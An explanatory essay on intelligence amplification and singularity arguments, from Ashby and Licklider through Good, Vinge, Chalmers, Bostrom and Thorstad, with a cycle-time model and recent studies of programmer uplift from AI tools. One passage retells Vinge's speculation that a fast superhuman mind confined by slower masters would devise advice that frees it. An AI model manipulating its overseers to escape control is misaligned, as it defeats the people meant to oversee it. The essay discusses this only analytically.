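# Intelligence amplification as a route to a singularity: AI tools, brain implants, networks and uploads

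## What is intelligence amplification, and what singularity is it meant to bring?

Intelligence amplification (IA) is the use of technology to extend what people can think and do. People usually contrast it with artificial intelligence that thinks on its own. Writing and pocket calculators are modest examples of IA. More ambitious ones include AI tools that work alongside a person, brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both) and networks that help groups solve problems together. The most radical form, which nobody has yet achieved, is the upload, a computer model of a particular person's brain detailed enough to reproduce its inner workings.

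Much of the interest in IA among people who think about the long-term future goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that amplified humans could set off the same runaway growth in intelligence that others expected from AI. Greater intelligence would create still greater intelligence, at ever shorter intervals, until older models of the future no longer applied. He called this event the Singularity. His essay joined two lines of thought already some thirty years old, one about machines that help people think and one about machines that design better machines.

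### Early proposals for amplifying the intellect

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) wrote of amplifying intelligence as an engine amplifies muscle. He pointed out that humanity gained its mechanical strength from the steam engine, in which a small effort at the controls directs a much larger flow of power from the fuel, and not from breeding stronger labourers. For thought, he chose selection as the quantity to amplify. He argued that solving a puzzle comes down to picking the right element from a set of candidates, and that intelligence tests mostly score how well people pick. If intellectual power is the power to select, then a machine that selects on a person's behalf, by a criterion the person has chosen, amplifies it.

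Klaus Krippendorff's dictionary entry on the Principia Cybernetica Web describes the resulting device as two systems in a loop. One generates possible courses of action, the other tests them against the criterion, and the loop stops when a candidate passes. The designer need not know the full range of candidates in advance. In principle, the generator could be random. Time's article *Intelligence Amplifier* quoted Ashby's remark that any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers. But there are about 10^42 possible strings of thirty letters, so a machine that searched at random for one correct thirty-letter answer would never finish. Ashby's amplifier is therefore useful only to the extent that its generator does better than chance.

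In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist and computer scientist, kept a record of his working hours. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think. He spent it searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. When he compared six experiments on how noise affects the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours putting the data into comparable form and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He found, with some embarrassment, that he had often chosen problems according to whether the clerical work was feasible.

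Licklider's remedy was a close partnership between people and computers, which he likened to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, run them against data and display the output. The computers of 1960 followed procedures that a programmer had fixed beforehand. Licklider wanted people to be able to use them earlier, while still working out what the question was, and in situations that moved too fast to wait a week for the computing centre.

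The 85 per cent comes from one man observing himself, and he doubted that it was typical. It does allow a rough calculation. If machines took over all of that work and did it instantly, the remaining 15 per cent would take as long as before, and the same person would get through a little under seven times as much. That is a large gain with a ceiling on it. (The freedom to take on problems that were previously too laborious might be worth more than the speed, but it is much harder to put a number on.)

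Licklider also thought the partnership would be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

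Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, treated a person and the tools, concepts and methods they use as a single system to be improved in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). By augmentation he meant increasing a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions, including to problems that had seemed insoluble. A better notation or a better way of running a project could matter as much as a better machine.

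Engelbart also had the idea of a feedback loop, which the others had not developed. People's tools for handling information limit how well they can develop new tools, so better tools ought to make them better toolmakers. He called this principle bootstrapping and ran his laboratory on it. His staff built a computer system called NLS, used it for their daily work, and drew on that experience to improve it. In 1968 they demonstrated it in public, with a mouse, hypertext and word processing, years before most people had seen any of these.

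This was a deliberate early attempt at self-improving IA, and it produced remarkable inventions but no runaway improvement. It is weak evidence either way, because the laboratory ended for ordinary reasons. Some of the researchers left for Xerox's research centre in the early 1970s, military and space funding dwindled, and the institute transferred what remained to a commercial firm.

### Good's intelligence explosion

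The other line of thought comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected people to build the first such machine, probably out of artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. The argument behind this takes up a few lines, which Vinge reprinted in his essay. In steps, it goes like this:

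1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

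The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. The machine is by definition a better designer than any human engineer, but it doesn't follow that it can design something better than itself, which might be a much harder task. The passage also contains no estimate of how long each round of design would take, or of how much better each machine would be than the last.

An earlier version suggests why Good was not troubled by this. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and then, for a further small percentage increase in cost, "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. If only a small increase in cost separates an ordinary mind from Newton's, the next step up looks cheap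 too. This assumes that difficulty grows slowly with intelligence. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which suggests that he was too optimistic about difficulty in general.

Good wrote about machines, but the second step of his argument doesn't require the designer to be a machine. A person whom technology had made far better at designing would serve equally well, if that person designed the next improvement to people. Vinge took up this possibility.

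### Vinge's four routes

Vinge presented his essay at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up, and there seemed to be no reason why it would not include creating still more intelligent beings on a still shorter time scale. He stated this argument without reference to machines. He compared the change to one in evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such tests much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

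Vinge listed four ways in which such minds might arise:

- Engineers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that the users themselves would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

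He called the approach through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, in contrast to the AI project. The list leaves out uploads, which fit awkwardly on either side of this contrast because an upload would start as a human mind and run as software.

Vinge thought it very likely that IA was a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI. His main reason was that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". IA adds to a working mind, so its developers do not have to find out what human intelligence is and then build a machine that has all of it. He offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural: Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to more primitive, crystalline forms, and Lynn Margulis's view that mutual dependence between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. He did not want less money for AI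 research, and expected progress in each field to help the other.

He also noticed that IA was already under way, mostly unrecognised by its developers. He counted every improvement in people's ability to get information or pass it on as some increase over natural intelligence. A person with a PhD and a good workstation, he wrote, could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. By this standard IA is everywhere and began long ago, so it is easier to say that IA is progressing than to say what would count as its arrival.

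He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, to see whether a team could beat either alone. He also proposed group software whose designers would treat the group as a single "combination organism", and decision-support systems in which the user and the program guide each other. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the Singularity first. He also gave rough data rates for direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes and a detailed knowledge of how vision works. He thought it would be vastly harder to add a high-bandwidth channel to the ones the brain already has.

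Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that range remain. The range covers all of the routes together, and he based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much hardware a mind needs. At a workshop in 1992, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, and another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or roughly 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's range.

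Vinge had hoped that IA would also be the clearly safer approach, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two meanings of "greater than human" while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. One is a mind with human abilities that merely runs faster, which he called *weakly superhuman*. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would live through about 19,000 years in one week of outside time. Vinge compared its situation to that of a person confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with advice to the masters that happened to set the prisoner free.

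*Strong superhumanity* would be a better kind of mind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what that would be like. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. At the same millionfold rate, those thousand years would take about nine hours. More time alone would not enable a dog to do algebra. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

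The example is persuasive about dogs but less so about people. Human brains have probably changed little in the last several thousand years, yet in that time people have gone from the first writing to computers, because they record what they learn and build on it. A weakly superhuman mind with a good library might therefore make a lot of progress, and might work out how to rewire itself. Speed alone could then lead indirectly to strong superhumanity. Whether it would depends on how hard the rewiring is, which the dog example doesn't address.

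In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster, which is Vinge's weak superhumanity. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, which corresponds to Vinge's strong superhumanity. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser intellects, organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or group across many general fields. Vinge's division between weak and strong did not include this third form, though one of his routes was a network that becomes superintelligent together with its users. Bostrom also argued that any one of the three could in time develop the technology to create the other two.

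The routes to amplification are meant to produce different forms of greater intelligence. An upload on fast hardware mainly offers speed, while a network of people offers collective intelligence. Advocates of brain implants often hope for intelligence of higher quality, but a faster connection between a brain and a computer would not by itself improve the brain.

### Three things called a singularity

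The word "singularity" has at least three meanings in this literature, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, separated in a 2007 essay. All of them appear in Vinge's writing.

One meaning of "singularity" is accelerating change. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quoted the remark, but von Neumann seemed to him to mean normal progress. Vinge wrote that without superhuman intellect, the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

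Another meaning of "singularity" is a future that nobody can predict. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not describe. The reasoning is that a person cannot foresee in detail what a much more intelligent being will do, because that would take the same intelligence. This meaning is hard to reconcile with accelerating change. People who believe in smooth acceleration like to extend the curve to predict dates, but such predictions are worthless beyond the point where the future becomes unpredictable.

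The remaining meaning is Good's explosion, in which intelligence produces more intelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use both "technological singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for the same chain of events, which leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than all of humanity. Yudkowsky's later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes the process as cognitive reinvestment, in which a mind uses its abilities to improve them, much as an investor puts returns back into a fund.

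One of the three claims can be true without the others. Technology might accelerate for a century without producing a superhuman mind. A single jump in intelligence could make the future unpredictable without leading to a second jump. From here on, "singularity" means the self-feeding explosion, provided that it is fast enough to count as a rapid transition. This is the most definite of the three claims and the only one with a mechanism that evidence can support or undermine. There is no agreed threshold for "rapid". Vinge later distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than a hundred hours.

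### Two questions for every route

Amplifying human intelligence can lead to a singularity in this sense only if the technology makes people more capable and that gain shortens the time to the next one.

Making people more capable does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. Writing made people enormously more capable and surely helped them invent further aids to thought, but the printing press came more than four thousand years later. Or suppose an implant doubled the speed at which engineers think, but each new model needed five years of trials in patients. The engineers would finish their designs sooner but still have to wait for the trials, so their cycle time, the interval from one generation of improved minds or tools to the next, would hardly change.

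An intelligence explosion in Good's sense could also happen without amplifying human intelligence. AI systems might design better AI systems at a growing pace while people became no more capable than before.

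## When would smarter people produce still smarter people ever faster?

Good and Vinge both expected greater intelligence to create still greater intelligence, but neither spelled out what has to be true for the process to continue. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to in *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote mainly about AI, but his argument lets the designer at each stage be a person or a machine, and in it he counted people with brain implants as artificial systems. It therefore also covers intelligence amplification, although some of its steps are harder to defend for people than for software.

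### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
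3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

He suggested reading "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

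Intelligence amplification already meets the equivalence premise, because humans exist. The extension premise is less secure. Chalmers supported it by saying that people will probably create AI by an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Software usually qualifies, since programmers can nearly always improve a program or train it for longer. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving babies doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same mind. Chalmers thought that emulations might still help indirectly, if they ran on fast hardware or if researchers learned enough from them to modify them.

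The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can design a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the process reaches it in 49 steps.

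Chalmers considered this thesis the most promising place to attack the argument. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would then improve on the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%, so endless self-improvement is not enough for an explosion.

Percentages like these assume a scale of intelligence on which they are meaningful. Chalmers noted that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version needs only a *self-amplifying capacity*, an ability for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be one. Other abilities would then explode only to the extent that they correlate with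 the self-amplifying capacity.

For human intelligence amplification to speed itself up, it has to make people better at developing further amplification. A tool that doubled every physicist's output would help only if slow progress in physics were delaying the next amplification tool.

### How long each generation takes

The proportionality thesis leaves open how long each step takes. To get a fast explosion, Chalmers added the premise that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He also described a "speed explosion", an idea that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own time to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. To an outside observer, the first generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Without physical limits, infinitely many generations would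 fit into four years.

All 49 steps of the earlier example would also fit in that time. If each step instead took twenty years, about the time a child needs to grow up, all 49 would take 980 years. The proportionality thesis holds in both cases, and only the time per step differs.

A person who still thinks with neurons does not benefit from faster hardware, as Chalmers acknowledged. He thought that an enhanced brain might well find further enhancements that ordinary people would miss, but that biological processing has speed limits and the brain's architecture may impose others. He suspected that enhancement which keeps a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

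Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people, or the systems they create, might not want to take the next step. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent an explosion, because a foreign power might then get there first. Human enhancement also meets reluctance because the next generation of the technology may have to be implanted in someone's head. Safety trials fit awkwardly into his scheme. They are hardly a defeater, because they do not prevent people from using their capacity to create better minds, but they can still make an explosion impossible.

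### Engelbart's bootstrapping

Engelbart's bootstrapping was an attempt to create this kind of feedback among people. He later divided an organisation's activities into three levels. Level A is its ordinary work, level B improves how it does that work, and level C improves how it makes improvements. For example, a hospital treats patients (A), revises its procedures (B), and might look for quicker ways to find out which procedures work (C). According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, an organisation that gets better at improving will attempt more ambitious improvements in "tighter cycle times", while its rival continues to improve one step at a time.

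An explosion requires that behaviour, but Engelbart only predicted that organisations would show it, and he never published a way to measure the effect. In his 2003 talk *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, four decades after *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he was still urging people to invest in the idea. He argued that the criteria for funding innovation were short-sighted and focused on the wrong things.

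The economist Robin Hanson has asked why the argument for an explosion would not apply equally to Engelbart's tools. One answer is that the tools contributed too little to their own improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter of Bostrom's book on this subject, illustrates this with Google. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching, making its search engine 10% faster to use saves the company 0.05% of its working time, so it makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. At that rate, the company would need nearly 1,400 such improvements to double its speed.

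Bostrom's term *crossover* means the point at which a system's own actions contribute more to its improvement than other people's work on it. Google is far short of crossover in this example. It would get much closer if one set of tools helped its engineers with nearly everything they did. Similarly, how close a human amplifier is to crossover depends on how much of the work of developing the next amplifier it speeds up.

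### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. It is nearly true by definition that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the first divided by the second, but the equation helps show what different assumptions lead to.

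If both quantities stay constant, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, like compound interest. Bostrom's explosive case adds the assumption that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is also half as hard to improve. Growth is then *hyperbolic*, which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), gives the figures for Bostrom's example. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. (These figures follow if outside researchers work at a constant rate, and the system's contribution starts out equal to theirs and grows with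 its intelligence.)

Bostrom thought machine intelligence would probably go from human level to superintelligence within minutes to years. He was much less hopeful about several human routes. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises his chapter, better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Returns from drugs diminish too, though a few easy gains may remain. Genetic enhancement might get easier for a while as the methods improve, but each generation has to grow up first. Organisations as a whole are very hard to improve. The world puts vast effort into it and becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. He thought the Internet would be somewhat easier to improve, at least until the easy gains ran out.

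He found the recalcitrance of brain emulation hard to judge. Before the first emulation, researchers have to scan and interpret a physical brain, which is slow and expensive. Afterwards they can edit software, so recalcitrance would probably fall for a time before diminishing returns set in. If so, slow progress before the first emulation would be a poor guide to progress after it.

### A simple model of the cycle

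The condition for an explosion is easier to see in a model that counts time directly. The numbers below are only an illustration.

Let T0 be the time that unamplified people take to develop the first improvement. Each generation works k times faster than the one before, and each improvement is m times harder to develop than the last. After n generations, the task is m^n times as hard but people work k^n times as fast. The next cycle therefore takes

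T0 × (m/k)^n

If m is smaller than k, each cycle is shorter than the last, and their total length never exceeds T0 / (1 − m/k), however many there are. With k = 1.5 and m = 1.2, each cycle takes 80% as long as the one before it, so the limit is 5 × T0. The whole series would end within 100 years if the first cycle takes 20 years, or within five years if it takes one.

| Gain in speed (k) | Growth in difficulty (m) | Successive cycles, if the first takes 20 years | Result |
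|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2 years | Runaway within 100 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 20, 20, 20, 20 years | Steady growth of about 2% a year |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 20, 24, 28.8, 34.6 years | Growth continues but slows down |

In all three rows, people become 1.5 times faster with each cycle. Someone who watched only the first two or three cycles would see impressive gains in every case, and would have to time the cycles carefully to tell which row applied.

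The infinite number of cycles is physically impossible, but the model gives a dramatic result without it. With k = 1.5 and m = 1.2, people are more than a hundred times faster after twelve cycles. Those cycles take 93 years if the first takes 20, or a little under five years if the first takes one. The length of the first cycle matters a great deal because a runaway that takes a century, though mathematically the same as one that takes five years, is hardly the sudden event Vinge had in mind.

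### What a fixed delay does

The model assumes that faster thinking speeds up the whole cycle. But some parts of it, such as clinical trials, recovery from surgery and the time children need to grow up, may take as long as before. If these parts add a fixed delay d, each cycle takes

d + T0 × (m/k)^n

Even if the thinking part shrinks almost to nothing, each cycle still takes at least the delay d. In t years there can be at most t/d cycles, so people's speed can grow at most by a factor of k^(t/d). Growth is therefore at most exponential, without the ever shorter doubling times of a runaway. With k = 1.5 and d = 20 years, the limit is about 2% a year. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

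A fixed delay in each cycle rules out a rapid transition only if the delay is long. At k = 1.5, a thousandfold gain takes about 17 cycles. With a five-year delay for clinical trials, those cycles take at least 85 years. If the only delay were a week to test and release new software, they could take as little as four months. Growth would still be exponential, and so technically not a runaway, but the difference would not matter to people living through it.

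Amplified people might get around the limit by shortening the delay itself, for example by discovering an early sign in the blood or brain that predicts how a five-year trial will turn out. They might also get a bigger gain from each cycle, which would raise k and could make growth faster than exponential even with a fixed delay. Chalmers expected something like this, suggesting that a 10% gain would probably lead to a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation. Starting work on the next device before the current trial ends helps less than one might think, because the people doing it have not yet benefited from the current device.

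### Evidence that improvements get harder

The model's outcome depends on whether each gain speeds people up by more than the next step gets harder. The best evidence comes from the economics of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, compared the effective number of researchers with the progress they made across a range of industries, products and firms. It found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips by then took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

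According to Thorstad, the chip figures run from 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, that is about 21 doublings, so each one required roughly 14% more research than the one before. A team of fixed size would have taken about 14% longer over each doubling. Chip designers were using better computers all this time, and the count of researchers already reflects that help, so in the model the 14% estimates the ratio m/k, at about 1.14, rather than m alone. Chips are the best-known case of a technology that helps to design its own successor, and a ratio above 1 means that a fixed team's progress on them would have slowed down.

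That is strong evidence against an automatic explosion from better tools, but weaker evidence against one from better researchers. For most of this period, faster chips helped with only part of a chip designer's work, whereas a technology that improved all of a designer's thinking might have a much larger k. The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, which is probably an overestimate because researchers duplicate each other's work. If so, the extra researchers contributed less than their number implies, and the underlying ratio was closer to 1.

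Thorstad gives two more examples. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% after inflation, yet yields per acre grew 15% more slowly. The growth in yields per dollar of research therefore fell by nearly half. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Part of this fall may come from longer and more expensive trials, which would make it as much evidence about delays as about the difficulty of finding ideas.

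Progress can continue despite these results. Chip density kept doubling throughout the period because companies kept adding researchers. In an intelligence explosion, the technology itself would supply the extra effort by making each researcher more productive. The economic data cannot show how large that effect would be, because the technology does not yet exist.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad goes further and argues that nobody should have much confidence in a singularity. His argument concerns self-improving AI and a rise in intelligence of several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs more than a few suggestive considerations to support it. He cites a 1960 model that fitted a hyperbolic curve to past population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. That year has arrived, and United Nations projections from 2019 have the population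 levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He compares research to fishing in a pond. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are deeper and warier. A better angler would catch more of them, but would not change which fish are left. So he doesn't expect artificial researchers to escape diminishing returns, although he grants they would be better than people at keeping up with a large body of knowledge. He adds that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop rapid growth. For instance, the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

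Thorstad also thinks that Chalmers had far too little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed to Alan Turing, who seemed only a little better at design than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing a computer. So a device that raised everyone's score on intelligence tests might do little to improve their ability to design the next device.

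Thorstad's argument from computing performance is less convincing. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had led to only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess and Go use Elo ratings to measure skill, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear gain in Elo is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. This is the problem of scales that Chalmers raised. It doesn't show that Thorstad is wrong about the other tasks, but comparing linear with exponential growth can't settle the matter until people agree on what to measure.

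Diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out an explosion either. In the model, each improvement can be 20% harder than the last and the process still keeps accelerating if people get 50% faster each time. Thorstad acknowledges that several arguments for a singularity already model diminishing research productivity, but replies that even a small rate of decline becomes large over many rounds. It does, but the gains in speed compound over the same rounds. Chalmers also argued that a limited increase in intelligence, together with a large increase in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an explosion. This argument helps advocates of uploads more than advocates of implants, since an implant leaves most of the user's thinking at its old speed.

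Yudkowsky made returns on cognitive reinvestment the central issue before Thorstad wrote. He wanted each side to write down a curve showing how much additional thinking power a given investment of thinking power produces, and to say which curves the historical record already rules out. His evidence included the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. Evolution is the most relevant to improving brains, but it is hard to interpret. If selection pressure stayed about constant, and the later steps from ape to human took no longer than the earlier ones, then brains did not become much harder to improve over that range. But natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains improved, so the evolutionary record provides evidence about m but almost none about k.

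Thorstad's objections have less force against a more modest claim. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI that can speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. A few large gains in research speed might be enough for that, even if improvement then levelled off far short of the thousandfold increase that Thorstad doubts.

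## How much more do people get done with today's AI?

How fast amplification could build on itself depends partly on k, the factor by which each new generation of tools speeds people up. Many people already use AI tools at work, so researchers can try to measure k. They call the gain in speed, quantity or quality of work from using a tool *uplift*. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers took up AI early and nearly every change they make to code leaves a dated record.

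### Trials with programmers

The best-known trial, run by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large programs whose code is public. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

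The developers defined each task before the coin toss, so padding the code or splitting one task into several could not make them look more productive with AI. But the setting was narrow, since the developers knew their programs very well, the programs averaged 1.1 million lines, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The confidence interval for the increase in time ran from 2% to 39%, so the study is fairly good evidence that AI slowed developers down in this setting, but poor evidence of how much.

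*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, they took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The effect had apparently reversed direction since the first trial, though both intervals include zero.

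The researchers consider these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks in case the coin toss ruled out AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Tasks had also become harder to time, because some developers ran several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and did other work while they waited.

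One way around this is to give everybody AI and vary only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a rare estimate of the gain from one model to a later one, but it comes from a pilot on a single, easily scored task and doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

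### A company that wanted twice as much

Trials last hours or weeks, but people may need months to learn to use a tool well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output of *pull requests* within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for others to check and merge into the program. The company did not limit spending on AI. Its developers used Cursor and then Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released during this period.

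Developers produced an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of use. Only about 12% came when a developer first took up AI, and the rest built up with use.

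The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. A simple comparison gives an average gain of 42% over the whole period of use. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started give 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. That is plausible, but the estimates are too far apart to support a single figure.

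The developers do not seem to have gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Still, none of this measures what the additional code was worth. The gain was 44% in newer code but 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller gain might have been due to chance. This fits METR's first result, since the developers in that study worked on old and complicated programs.

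The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which counts against a sudden fall in quality, but these data would not show problems that take years to appear.

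### From more code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code turns into software that people can use. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It included three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which take an assignment and return with a pull request (a proposed change to the code). The researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer who was active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

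With all three kinds of tool, developers made 180% more *commits* (saved sets of changes) but only 30% more releases (versions ready for users). The table shows the separate effects of the first two tools, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them.

| Output | Gain with autocomplete | Gain with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
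| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
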